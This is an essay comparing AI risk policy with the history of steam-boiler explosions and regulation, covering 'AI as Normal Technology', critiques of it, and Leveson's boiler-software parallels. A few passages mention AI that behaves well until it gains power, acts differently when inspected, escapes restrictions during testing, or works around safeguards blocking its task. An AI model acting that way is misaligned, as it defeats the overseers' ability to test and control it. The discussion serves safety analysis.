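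Different factors limit the speed of each stage. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, because better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But that took more than two decades, since a company can't safely test poor software on every road. Much of the knowledge in a business is also unwritten, so a developer can't simply train a model on it.

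The limits on adoption are strictest where mistakes do the most harm. "Against Predictive Optimization" lists about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as scores for criminal risk. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models are harder to check before use. Epic, a maker of hospital software, found its sepsis prediction tool accurate in testing, but the tool missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its accuracy in testing depended partly on doctors having already spotted the illness.

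They conclude from this that most benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, rather than when researchers develop it. If so, how quickly new models appear matters less, because organisations have many chances to intervene before a model does anything important. They want organisations to use methods from system safety and computer security, such as automatic shutdowns and strict limits on what a program can access. They expect market pressure to encourage this in many cases, and want regulation where it doesn't.

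But they don't think markets always reward safety. They list mining, meatpacking and American steamboats among the industries where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulators made them bear the cost. Self-driving cars are their more hopeful example. They describe Waymo as cautious, and it pulled ahead of Cruise, which was more aggressive and lost its licence. Social media is their counterexample, because it is so hard to prove that a particular product caused a particular harm. They exclude military AI from the analysis.

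Their main defence against catastrophic risks is resilience. They say governments should set up early-warning systems, require companies to report failures, protect whistleblowers and help defenders use AI. The alternative, which they call nonproliferation, is to limit who can have powerful AI, for example through licences for developers, export controls on chips, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

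They give two main objections to nonproliferation. First, the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become ever more intrusive. Second, if only a few companies can supply powerful models, thousands of products will share the same weaknesses and could all fail from the same cause, on the scale of the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

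But they acknowledge that resilience has a drawback too. Competition and open models would make society less dependent on any one developer but would also make a superintelligent AI harder to contain, if anyone built one. Governments therefore can't adopt both sides' policies and expect to be safe in either case.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls a catastrophe from misaligned AI speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero. It argues that a system that took its orders too literally would fail at small jobs, so nobody would trust it with large ones. This argument works for clumsy systems but not for one that behaves well until it has power. The paper's reply is that deception is an engineering problem, and that developers have the advantage that they can examine a model's internal workings. That may be right, but it assumes researchers will learn to recognise deception there. The later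 guide to the paper accepts that its view is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

### Thompson's objection

Many readers accept this account's economic claims but doubt its claims about safety. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) is one of them. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, he calls the essay one of the wisest pieces about AI he has read, and notes that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. He also agrees that new technologies normally go through an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as coal mining did.

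He worries that AI may not stay normal. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". If AI models become able to build better models, their abilities could grow faster than laws or institutions can cope with. He cites Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that this will begin by 2028.

Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say he is most concerned about cyberattacks, biological weapons, and dangerous abilities that even a model's developers didn't expect. He thinks these could justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling some models.

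In their reply, they concede that although slow adoption makes AI unlikely to destroy millions of jobs at once, someone who wants to cause harm doesn't have to wait for it. A criminal doesn't need a compliance department's approval or retrained staff. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

They are hopeful about that balance because of what happened with earlier hacking tools. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these programs because they knew their own systems better. The authors admit that the change was painful, and that for a time teenagers could bring down major websites. They also accept that AI could give attackers the advantage again, leaving schools, hospitals and power grids at real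 risk.

They object that restriction would gain very little time. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Openly available models are only a few months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of reach, a government would have to control what companies release, and perhaps what researchers publish. The United States tried something similar with encryption in the 1990s. It restricted exports and investigated a programmer, then gave up most of the controls, and encryption later made online banking possible.

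The comparison with encryption is weaker than it looks, because encryption mostly protects people, whereas a tool that finds weaknesses in hospital computers can also help people attack them. But the paper is right that a few months' delay is worth little if nobody uses it. According to the paper, governments neglect resilience because it requires many agencies and legislators to cooperate, while a president can restrict a company alone. This explains the neglect, but it is also a reason to doubt that governments will build resilience in time.

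Even if attackers can skip the slow work of changing an organisation, defenders usually can't. A hospital that wants to protect itself has to find money, update old equipment and train its staff, which are the same obstacles that slow the spread of AI in general. Slow diffusion could therefore make misuse more dangerous, because it delays defenders but not attackers. A short restriction on release might be most valuable in this situation, and the authors accept that it could help for a while.

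### Does slow diffusion make AI safer?

Slow adoption probably limits the harm from accidents with AI products, which is the strongest argument for calm. If few hospitals use a faulty tool, it can harm few patients, and other hospitals can learn from the failure before they buy the tool.

Much of the delay in adopting AI for high-risk work comes from safety rules. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical devices, enforce many of the limits in this work. A government can't cite the slow spread of medical AI as a reason to relax the rules that slowed it.

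Slow adoption also doesn't protect against harm that a model causes before customers start using it. For example, an AI agent could break into another company's computers while its developer is still testing it.

The steamboat dates confirm that a technology's economic importance is a poor guide to its dangers. Parliament investigated steamboat explosions in 1817, when steam was adding about 0.02 percentage points a year to British growth. In the United States, Congress had already passed two laws on steamboat safety before steam overtook water as a source of power in the 1860s.

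Boilers killed people early in the adoption of steam power because steamboats put many passengers close to them. A passenger's risk depended more on the condition of the boiler on board than on the number of boilers in the country. Similarly, the risk from an AI system depends on what it can reach, such as a power grid or a bank's payment system, and how much damage it could do there. The Census survey and the productivity figures don't measure either of these.

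### The length of the regulatory delay

The slow regulation of steamboats shows why people worry about legislators falling behind. Thirty-five years passed between the British inquiry of 1817 and the American steamboat law of 1852, the first to have much effect. If the leading AI model changes every seven weeks, it would change about 260 times in that period.

Legislators have moved much faster with AI than they did with steamboats. The European Union's powers to enforce its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, less than four years after the release of ChatGPT. At the same rate, the leader would change about 27 times in that period. In years, the delay is around a tenth of the one for steamboats.

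The result depends heavily on the dates chosen. The steamboat calculation starts in one country and ends in another. Ending it with the first American act, in 1838, would make the delay 21 years and about 156 changes. Running it from Fulton's voyage in 1807 to the central inspection service of 1871 would make it 64 years and nearly 480 changes. The end dates also mark different kinds of event, since the European date is when officials gained powers and the steamboat date is when a law worked. The 1838 act had also given officials powers, but boilers continued to explode after it passed.

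The seven-week figure is also a poor measure of danger. A new leading model may be only slightly better than the last one and bring no new hazard, while a single model could bring several. Engines also kept improving between 1817 and 1852, but historians don't measure that period by the number of new engine designs.

A law can remain useful as better models appear. California's vetoed bill would have become outdated quickly because its thresholds were fixed, but a requirement to report serious accidents could stay relevant through hundreds of new models. Similarly, an inspector could test whether a boiler held its pressure without knowing who had built that year's best engine.

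## A case history of high-pressure steam boilers

Inspectors began testing boilers in this way only after half a century of explosions. Engineers started selling high-pressure engines soon after 1800, but Congress didn't require pressure tests on passenger steamboats until 1852, and American makers of boilers used on land had no common code until 1914. The historian John Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) covers the steamboats and describes how Americans slowly learned that owners' self-interest would not keep passengers safe. *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (Leveson, 1992) draws advice for programmers from the same history and remains the most developed use of it.

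### How a boiler bursts

A boiler is a closed vessel in which a fire turns water to steam. The pressure of the steam keeps the remaining water liquid well above its ordinary boiling point, and this hot water holds much of the energy that an explosion releases. In *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, Marten described to fellow engineers in 1866 how a boiler explodes. When a tear opens in the shell, the pressure on the water drops, and the whole body of water starts turning to steam at once. The new steam rips the boiler apart and throws the pieces.

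Marten was the chief engineer of a company that inspected and insured boilers. He found that a sudden surge of pressure was seldom to blame. Usually the pressure crept up to the bursting point, or the shell wore away until it could no longer bear its normal load. He collected records of 1,046 explosions, which had killed 4,076 people, and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Wear, corrosion or deteriorated plates | 145 |
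| Excess pressure, from blocked or overweighted safety valves or other carelessness | 137 |
| Faulty construction or neglected repairs | 125 |
| Collapse of internal tubes | 119 |
| Too little water, mineral deposits or bad installation | 114 |
| Lightning, fire and other outside causes | 9 |
| Unknown | 397 |

Marten warned that many of these causes were probably wrong. Still, excess pressure accounts for only about a fifth of the explosions with a stated cause. Even a perfect safety valve would not have prevented an explosion in a boiler too rusted to hold its usual pressure.

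### Watt's objection to high pressure

James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton built engines that ran at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Watt knew that higher pressure would give more power for less money, but he opposed it because he thought the risk of explosion was unacceptable. His patent gave him some control over its use until the patent expired in 1800. Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States then designed engines in which high-pressure steam pushed the piston directly. According to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, Trevithick and others worked at more than 30 pounds per square inch.

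In September 1803, a boiler exploded at Greenwich. The boy who knew how to work the engine had gone to catch eels, and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve. *Why programs fail and get hacked* (Yodaiken, 2005) quotes this account from a history of steam power and compares modern software to boilers before they had safety equipment. Trevithick complained that Boulton and Watt were misreporting an explosion in newspapers and private letters. Watt's warning about high-pressure steam was sincere as far as anyone can tell, but his firm also sold the low-pressure alternative.

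His campaign slowed the adoption of high-pressure steam in England without stopping it. Steamboats were the first to use it widely. In June 1816, a boiler on the *Washington* burst near Marietta, Ohio, and threw scalding water over the crew. The US Commissioner of Patents later estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. The historian Louis Hunter estimated about 3,270 deaths for the same years. Both men had to rely on newspapers and incomplete government reports.

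High pressure is less certain to have been the main cause of explosions than Watt's supporters assumed. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, 185 steamboats blew up on western rivers over three decades, and only 45 in the rest of the country. High-pressure engines were standard in the West. But Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, cite a congressional report showing that up to the early 1830s, explosions of lower-pressure boilers had injured more people. Neither comparison accounts for how far each kind of boat travelled or how many people it carried.

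### Why the first safeguards failed

Explosions continued to increase even after engineers fitted boilers with safety valves and fusible plugs. A fusible plug was a piece of soft metal that was supposed to melt if the boiler became too hot, giving warning or letting steam out.

One reason was that engineers had learned a great deal about how steam behaves in an engine's cylinder but much less about what happens inside a boiler. Some thought that steam split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. Others thought that water touching overheated metal flashed into steam too fast for any valve to release. French law required steamboats to have alloy plugs designed to melt at a set temperature. Nobody had foreseen that steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the alloy, so that what remained no longer melted at that temperature.

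The other reason was that designers expected owners and operators to be careful and competent. Many operators put bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure and get more work from the engine. A British factory inspector doubted whether one engine man in ten understood the pressure he was working at, and knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. Steamboat owners also had trouble finding skilled people, and the men who ran the engines sometimes had only three months' training.

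Even a well-meaning crew could cause an explosion. Captains kept the fires burning at each landing because raising steam again took time. But the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did. The water boiled away, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. This is why most steamboat explosions happened at or near a dock. Crews knew that low water was dangerous, but they didn't know why it was.

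The remedy was a separate pump, known as the "doctor", which supplied the boilers with water even when the boat stood still. It came into wide use shortly before 1852. The pump kept the metal from overheating, while a fusible plug could only react after the metal had overheated. A captain also had little reason to disable the pump, since it didn't make him choose between speed and safety.

### From the first inquiries to the 1852 act

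The British and American inquiries of 1817 proposed much of what eventually worked. Marten says that a fatal explosion in London in 1815 led Parliament to appoint its Select Committee, while Leveson names an explosion on a steam-powered boat, followed by several in industry. The committee recommended wrought-iron boilers, inspection, pressure tests, and two safety valves, each set at a third of the test pressure. The inspection plan was never carried out because, Bartrip says, the government had no engineers to do the work. In the same year, a panel in Philadelphia recommended testing boilers much as gunmakers tested barrels and locking one of two safety valves to prevent tampering, but the state legislature ignored the panel.

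So a shortage of ideas doesn't explain the delay over the next 35 years. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a paper by a Harvard law student, lists the obstacles in Congress as opposition from steamboat owners, disagreement about what caused explosions, and doubts about whether the Constitution allowed Congress to interfere. Senator Thomas Hart Benton helped defeat one bill by saying that he travelled widely, always asked whether the machinery was in good order, and had never been in an accident.

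Experiments could remove only one of the obstacles, the disagreement about causes. In 1830, an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed perhaps 60 people at Memphis. Treasury Secretary Samuel Ingham then offered money to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts that had already begun an inquiry. The physicist Alexander Dallas Bache listed experiments that he expected to cost about $1,500. Historians regard Ingham's funding as the first federal research grant.

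Bache's group built a small glass boiler, so that they could see inside it, and an iron one three feet long. When they injected water into hot boilers, the pressure fell, and it fell further when they added more water. The flash theory had predicted the opposite. The group also showed that water did not split into explosive gases. In a quarry outside the city, they slowly raised the pressure in test boilers until the boilers burst, which disproved the western boatmen's belief that only a sudden rise was dangerous. A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, measured how heat affected the strength of iron and copper.

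The institute reported in 1836 and 1837, recommending inspection, minimum standards for equipment and staff, and penalties. But the separate edition of the boiler report had only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it until the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts in 1849. Old theories lasted even longer, and in 1866 an English jury blamed exploding gas for a boiler failure that Marten attributed to a manhole weakening the shell.

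Congress acted before most boatmen had heard of the findings. In April 1838, the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues give 151 deaths, while *Invention & Technology*'s figures of more than 300 aboard and 117 survivors imply over 180. The House then passed a bill it had been resisting. The act required boiler inspections twice a year but didn't say what inspectors should look for. Inspectors' only pay was $5 from the owner for each inspection, so they had reason to be quick and agreeable. Even honest inspectors could learn little about a boiler's strength by looking at it.

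The act also relied on liability. A court could treat any explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner proved otherwise. Few people sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. Britain had a similar experience after the Fatal Accidents Act of 1846 gave bereaved families a right to compensation. In 1871 an engineer told a parliamentary committee that he knew of no case brought under that act against a boiler user.

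More disasters led to the second act in August 1852. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia article, says that seven explosions had killed more than 700 people in the previous eight months. That number may be too high, since the figures in Langlois and colleagues' study imply about 240 deaths from explosions on western rivers in all of 1852. Western shipowners supported reform, partly because they wanted the government to pay for inspections.

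The new law required inspectors to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working level, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. They could order repairs at any time and license engineers and pilots. Each boat needed a proper supply of feed water and a safety valve in a locked case, as the Philadelphia panel had proposed in 1817. Congress also denied passenger steamboats their papers until they complied. The act provided for nine supervising inspectors (Stein 1992, *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*). Langlois and colleagues date the Steamboat Inspection Service to this act, though Congress did not put a single official in charge of the inspectors until 1871.

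### Did the 1852 act work?

Burke thought that the unregulated system had failed and that regulation put it right. Langlois and colleagues tested this with new estimates of explosions and of how far people travelled on western rivers. Multiplying their rates by their distances gives the number of explosions and deaths in each year:

| Year | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths |
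|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 | 4 | 80 | 30 |
| 1838 | 594 | 14 | 24 | 282 |
| 1852 | 2,036 | 16 | 7.9 | 238 |
| 1853 | 2,295 | 5 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 1860 | 2,777 | 6 | 2.2 | 111 |

Between 1825 and 1852, the risk of an explosion per mile fell by about 90%, but the number of explosions quadrupled because people travelled forty times as far. The number of AI incidents can likewise rise because more people are using AI, even if each use is becoming safer.

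To separate the effect of the law from this trend, the economists fitted an equation to the figures for 1825 to 1860:

log(explosion rate) = a + b(time) + c log(fleet age) + d log(crowding) + e(law)

The last variable is 0 up to 1852 and 1 afterwards. Its estimated coefficient, e, is −1.049, which means the explosion rate was about 65% lower after the act than the other variables would predict. A similar variable for the 1838 act had no measurable effect. A break in 1848 or 1850 was not statistically significant, and breaks in 1854 and 1856 fitted less well than one at the true date.

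This is good evidence that the second act helped, though it comes from a first draft with only eight years of figures after the law. The doctor pump, better water gauges and wrought-iron boiler heads spread at about the same time, and the equation can't fully separate their effects from the law's. Deaths had also risen again by 1860, though explosions remained rare.

The economists' own evidence gives only limited support to their suggestion that government research may have done more for safety than regulation did. Risk was falling long before most boatmen could have read the Franklin Institute's findings, so the early improvement probably came from thousands of small changes by mechanics and boatbuilders. Research probably mattered most by showing Congress and its inspectors which safety measures were worth requiring.

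### Boilers on land

The 1852 act covered passenger steamboats but not factories or locomotives, and it didn't end disasters on the rivers. In April 1865, three boilers on the *Sultana* exploded upriver from Memphis and set the boat on fire. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), puts the death toll at more than 1,500.

Many factory owners thought of boiler explosions as acts of God and expected to lose a worker or two. A group of young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, disagreed, and in 1866 members of their discussion club helped found the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (now HSB), which sold inspection and insurance together. The insurance gave owners a reason to accept inspections and the company a reason to do them properly.

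British engineers had tried inspection without insurance. In 1855, steam users in Manchester set up an association whose inspectors visited members' boilers and gave advice. Its founder, the engineer William Fairbairn, also hoped to remove any excuse for government inspection. Only a fraction of the city's boiler users joined, and the association lost business to insurers until it accepted financial liability. But insurance had weaknesses too. Some owners bought a small policy just to get a cheap inspection, and an insurer with little money at stake sometimes didn't bother to inspect. An insurer could refuse to renew the policy on a dangerous boiler but couldn't shut the boiler down. By 1870, private inspectors were visiting fewer than a fifth of Britain's boilers.

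Parliament's Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 provided for inquiries after explosions but did not require preventive inspections. Leveson attributes Britain's much lower toll than America's by 1905 to the enforcement of high standards, but Bartrip's history offers little support for that explanation in the case of boilers on land. He found that deaths began to fall around 1870, before the act, even as the use of boilers grew. He suggests several possible causes, including stronger steel, better riveting, private inspection and improved medical care.

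American boilers became larger, and typical pressures rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890. In March 1905, a boiler explosion in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. A board drafted rules on pressure limits and fittings, and the state legislature endorsed them. The Massachusetts inspection law of 1907, quoted in the court opinion *Commonwealth v. Breakwater Co* (Rugg, 1913), covered all steam boilers with some exceptions, such as those under federal jurisdiction.

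ASME published its first national code for stationary boilers in 1914, more than a century after engineers began building high-pressure boilers. Some boiler makers opposed limits on pressure, railway managers wanted different inspection rules, and one Philadelphia manufacturer accused the society of trying to sabotage his company.

The high-pressure boiler was useful, and it spread before its makers understood how it failed. Competition discouraged caution, and protective devices failed because of bad theory and ordinary human behaviour. Risk fell as designs improved, and fell faster once inspectors had a test that measured the right thing. This history shows that a technology can follow such a course, and how each step led to the next. It can't show how often new technologies do so, since historians study boilers because so many exploded. Even among boilers, those on land in Britain became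 safer by a different route from those on American steamboats.

### From boilers to software and AI

Leveson was writing about ordinary programs that control dangerous machines, such as reactors, aircraft and medical devices. IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted her paper in 2021, almost thirty years after it first appeared. She draws six parallels between boilers and software. They need testing again for AI, because an AI model acquires most of its behaviour through training rather than from code that a programmer writes line by line.

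Her first parallel is that boilers lagged behind engines, just as software engineering lagged behind computer hardware. She recommends keeping safety software simple, and compares two programs for shutting down nuclear reactors. The program at Darlington in Canada had about 6,000 lines of very plain code, with separate hardware to catch some software errors. Its engineers could check the code mathematically as well as test it. The program proposed for Sizewell B in England had 100,000 lines, ran on 300 to 400 microprocessors, and was too complex for the same checks. It also combined normal reactor control with emergency shutdown, so one fault might affect both.

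She also wants engineers to keep safeguards that don't depend on the software. Her example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Earlier machines of its type had hardware interlocks that physically prevented dangerous doses, but the Therac-25's designers left them out because they trusted the software. By her count, seven massive overdoses followed between 1985 and 1987, and four people died before the company added hardware protection. In *Safeware*, Leveson cautions that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so knowledge of how the company developed the software is incomplete.

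The lag clearly exists in AI, where developers can build models they can't fully explain. But the remedy has to change, because nobody can reduce a frontier model to 6,000 lines of checkable code. A developer can instead put a short, simple program around the model to control which files, accounts and machines it can reach, and check that program thoroughly. The lesson of the Therac-25 applies almost unchanged, because a model's good record is a poor reason to remove a safeguard that works independently of it.

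The second parallel is a lack of scientific understanding. Early engineers didn't know why boilers exploded, and Leveson complains that software researchers were inventing tools faster than they tested them. This parallel applies more strongly to AI. The Franklin Institute could learn from a three-foot boiler because iron and steam follow the same physical laws in a boiler ten times as long. Researchers who study a small AI model can't assume that a much larger one will behave the same way. They may also need to recheck their results when developers change the training method, whereas Johnson's measurements of iron remained useful for every new boat made of the same metal.

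She also sees an important difference from steam, because modern systems can cause much greater destruction. Boiler engineers learned from hundreds of explosions, each of which harmed a limited number of people. A catastrophic AI failure could do too much harm for society to learn this way.

Leveson's third parallel, that safeguards fail when they rest on a false theory, holds up best. Her example is N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer takes the majority answer. Engineers had borrowed the idea from hardware, where copies of a part wear out at different times. But design errors don't occur at random, and experiments cast doubt on the assumption that separate teams make independent mistakes. Supporters renamed the method "software diversity", which she calls misleading because diversity was what they needed to prove.

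AI developers take a similar risk when they use one model to check another. If both learned from similar data, they may miss the same problem, which would be a common-cause failure. The term "guardrail" can mislead people in the same way as "software diversity". It describes a filter's purpose, but someone still has to measure how often it works.

The fourth parallel is that boiler engineers looked for technical fixes and neglected the people who would use them. Leveson describes an airline, known for excellent maintenance, that gave its staff a program to help them make decisions. Maintenance got worse because the staff began to rely on the program and stopped taking responsibility. It improved again after the airline changed the program to provide only information, and only on request. Leveson gives no figures and doesn't name the airline, so the story is weak evidence on its own. But any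 office with an AI assistant could face the same danger, so the parallel applies directly to AI.

Fifth, people blamed steamboat crews for accidents that designers had made likely. Leveson cites an Air Force study of 681 in-flight emergencies, in which crews recovered from 659 equipment and maintenance problems and made only 10 errors. She also says that operators who must confirm each item on a screen get into the habit of pressing "enter" several times without reading. Someone who has to approve every action of an AI agent can easily do the same, and it would be unfair to blame only that person when something goes wrong.

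This parallel fails in one respect, because an AI agent does some of the operator's work itself. A boiler could not tamper with its own safety valve, but an agent trying to finish a task might switch off or work around a safeguard that is in its way. Its developer must therefore protect safeguards from the agent as well as from the people running it.

The last parallel is about skill. Leveson thought software engineers needed minimum standards of competence, as steamboat engineers had. She pointed out that many US government standards required a licensed engineer on critical projects, but no similar qualification for the people writing the software. AI developers are usually far better educated than the average steamboat engineer was, so their training in safety engineering is a bigger concern than their general competence. Licensing could help with that training, but it would help less with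 alignment, because the field hasn't yet agreed on methods that examiners could test.

### Restraint or safety engineering

Leveson compares three inventors who thought a new technology was dangerous. Watt campaigned against high-pressure steam. In the 1880s, Thomas Edison campaigned against high-voltage electricity and promoted a low-voltage system. Elihu Thomson also considered high voltage dangerous, but he designed safety devices for it and argued that companies with the best devices would have a commercial advantage. Watt and Edison only delayed the technologies they opposed. Leveson thinks Thomson's approach is more practical and recommends it for software.

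Thomson's approach depends on someone knowing how to build a device that works. In 1803 nobody knew how to build one for boilers, and valves and plugs kept failing for decades. Watt's caution was reasonable while that was so. Leveson's own advice also partly draws on his, since she wants engineers to add complexity slowly and to trust computers less. For AI, Thomson's approach suits hazards that engineers already understand, such as a program with access to more files than it needs. The case for restraint is stronger where nobody knows what a working safeguard would look like.

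But Watt's restraint was effective only while his patent lasted. After it expired, he and Boulton could refuse to build high-pressure engines, but less skilled engineers were willing to build them. An AI company that holds back a dangerous model faces the same problem, and has no patent to keep its competitors from building one.

### Badly written standards

Leveson wanted standards for critical software, but she warned that bad ones could slow progress or even increase risk. British rules for high-voltage electricity required more insulation than necessary, and critics blamed them for Britain's slow adoption of electric power. British engineers replied that looser American rules had made accidents common. Both sides may have been right, so the example is a better argument for drafting rules carefully than for having none.

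She was particularly worried about standards that treat reliability as safety. A reliable program does the same thing every time, even if that thing is dangerous. Other standards define safety as the reliability of protective devices, which discourages engineers from looking for ways to remove the hazard. A standard may also require a method that nobody has shown to work, or one that a manufacturer helped write into the standard because it sells that method. Companies may also feel they have no duty to do more than the standard requires, leaving the government responsible for a product it doesn't control.

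The steamboat inspectors provide an example of a poorly chosen requirement. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes a patented safety guard that the Treasury Department introduced after the 1852 act. Working engineers rebelled against the device, and Bernhardt treats it as a failure.

Leveson proposes a flexible standard that sets general criteria and lets competent people choose the method. The two steamboat acts suggest that the method can be left open but the required result should be specific. The 1838 act left almost everything to the inspector's judgement and had no measurable effect. The 1852 act required a boiler of any design to withstand one and a half times its working pressure, while allowing wide discretion over repairs.

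An AI standard could follow the same pattern by setting a result that a system must achieve under harsher conditions than it will meet in use. The hard part is finding an equivalent of the pressure test. A boiler is equally strong whether or not an inspector is present, but an AI model may behave differently when it is being inspected. The boiler test was also fairly safe, because inspectors could use cold water, which doesn't turn to steam when the shell splits. Testing whether an AI agent can escape its restrictions is more dangerous, because the agent may really escape during the test.

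## Injury records before and after safety rules

A pressure test can only show whether a particular boiler is sound. To judge whether a law requiring the test saves lives, researchers have to compare injuries with and without the law. People who cite old safety rules as a model for AI assume that this comparison would favour the rules.

### How to tell whether a rule worked

The number of deaths in an official record depends on three things:

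recorded deaths = exposure × risk × share recorded

Exposure is the amount of use, such as miles travelled, hours worked or boilers in service. Risk is the number of deaths per unit of exposure. The share recorded is the fraction of deaths that appear in the records. A safety rule is meant to lower risk, but often the only published figure is the number of recorded deaths.

The simplest test compares one place before and after a rule. It works only if nothing else changed at the same time. The figures for British boiler explosions that Bartrip takes from a parliamentary committee show how badly it can mislead:

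| Decade | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810s | 12 | 52 | 4.3 |
| 1820s | 13 | 28 | 2.2 |
| 1830s | 42 | 77 | 1.8 |
| 1840s | 104 | 209 | 2.0 |
| 1850s | 248 | 486 | 2.0 |
| 1860s | 483 | 710 | 1.5 |

A Manchester association of steam users began inspecting its members' boilers in 1855. The number of explosions in the table doubled afterwards, but Britain also had many more boilers by the 1860s and people were recording explosions more carefully, so the table alone can't show what effect inspection had. Bartrip says the early figures are almost certainly far too low. He also finds that deaths grew faster than steam horsepower between about 1840 and 1869, so wider use probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The drop in deaths per explosion in the 1860s may mean that explosions became less deadly or that people started to record small ones.

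The other common test compares two countries in the same year, one with the rule and one without. This avoids the problem of change over time, but countries differ in their machines, workers and record-keeping as well as their laws.

A better test takes the change in injuries in a place that adopted the rule and subtracts the change over the same years in a place that didn't. Economists call this difference in differences. It removes any trend the two places share, such as better medical care, but it still assumes that they would have changed in the same way without the rule.

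Langlois and colleagues compared the explosion rate on the western rivers after the 1852 steamboat act with the rate projected from the earlier trend, because they had no unregulated river to use as a comparison. In 1853, the actual rate was 2.2 explosions per billion person-miles, and the projected rate was 9.5. Multiplying each year's gap by the distance people travelled that year, then adding the results, gives roughly 80 explosions avoided between 1853 and 1860.

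But the gap shrank from 77% in 1853 to 42% in 1860, because boats would have kept getting safer even without the act. The act may have mainly brought forward improvements that would have come later, which still saves lives in the meantime. The same economists estimate that deaths fell by about 83%, but this is less certain than their estimate for explosions because one accident on a crowded boat can change a year's total.

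The 1838 act covered the same boats on the same rivers but had no measurable effect, so whether a rule works probably depends on what it requires.

### Boiler deaths in Britain and the United States

According to Leveson's paper on steam engines, which IEEE PSES reprinted, boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States in 1905, about 27 times as many.

The United States had about 84 million people that year and the United Kingdom about 43 million, which gives 4.6 boiler deaths per million Americans and 0.33 per million Britons. The American rate was about 14 times as high. Population is a poor measure of exposure, though, because a country with few boilers would have few boiler deaths even if its boilers were unsafe.

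The number of boilers would be a better divisor, but contemporaries could only estimate it roughly. In 1895, James Bryce, the minister responsible for trade, told the Commons that he had "no certain information" on how many boilers Britain had. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he assumed there were between 150,000 and 200,000. The United States had about 100,000 in 1890, according to ASME.

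Even these estimates rule out a larger number of boilers as the only reason the United States had more boiler deaths than Britain in 1905. If American boilers had been no deadlier than British ones, the United States would have needed about 27 times as many to have that many deaths, or at least 4 million. That is more than 40 times the number it had fifteen years earlier.

The estimates also suggest that Britain and the United States differed much less in explosions than in deaths. Bryce thought about one British boiler in 2,000 exploded each year. The nineteenth-century engineering handbook *Steam* gives 198 recorded explosions in the United States for 1887, or about one for every 500 boilers, so an American boiler was perhaps four times as likely to explode.

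The remaining difference is in deaths per explosion, and the two countries may have been counting different things. Hartford's records for 1880, quoted in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, list 170 explosions and 259 deaths, or about 1.5 deaths per explosion. Bryce's figures imply 75 to 100 British explosions a year. If that rate still held in 1905, most of that year's explosions killed nobody. British explosions may have been milder, but Britain had also had a law on explosion inquiries since 1882, so its officials may have recorded small failures of a kind that went unreported to American insurers. The Scientific American article also says that many American explosions went unrecorded.

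It is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to British safety rules. By 1905, Britain required a competent person to examine steam boilers in factories and workshops at least once every fourteen months, under the Factory and Workshop Act of 1901. But the low explosion rate Bryce gave dates from 1895, when Britain still had no general law requiring boiler inspection. A parliamentary committee had rejected such a law in 1871, partly because it thought inspection could not prevent many explosions. Bryce cited this view in 1895 when an MP asked him for a law. He also said that the proportion of boilers exploding had not changed since 1871. At face value, this means the 1882 law on inquiries had no effect on explosions, but the figures could hide a real improvement if that law led owners to report more small explosions.

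In about 1916, Fitch offered another explanation in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*. He blamed America's higher casualties on a national spirit of "hustle" and noted that American industry had grown and changed very quickly, while laws and working conditions in England had been more stable. His explanation is no better tested than Leveson's, that Britain enforced higher standards, and both are consistent with the figures of 14 and 383.

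Some politicians recognised that casualty figures needed to be set against the number of boilers in use. In 1902, the Commons ordered a table of boiler casualties at the request of Lord Charles Beresford. The form printed in Hansard has a column for the estimated number of boilers in use, next to the columns for people killed and injured.

### The St Louis explosion of 2017

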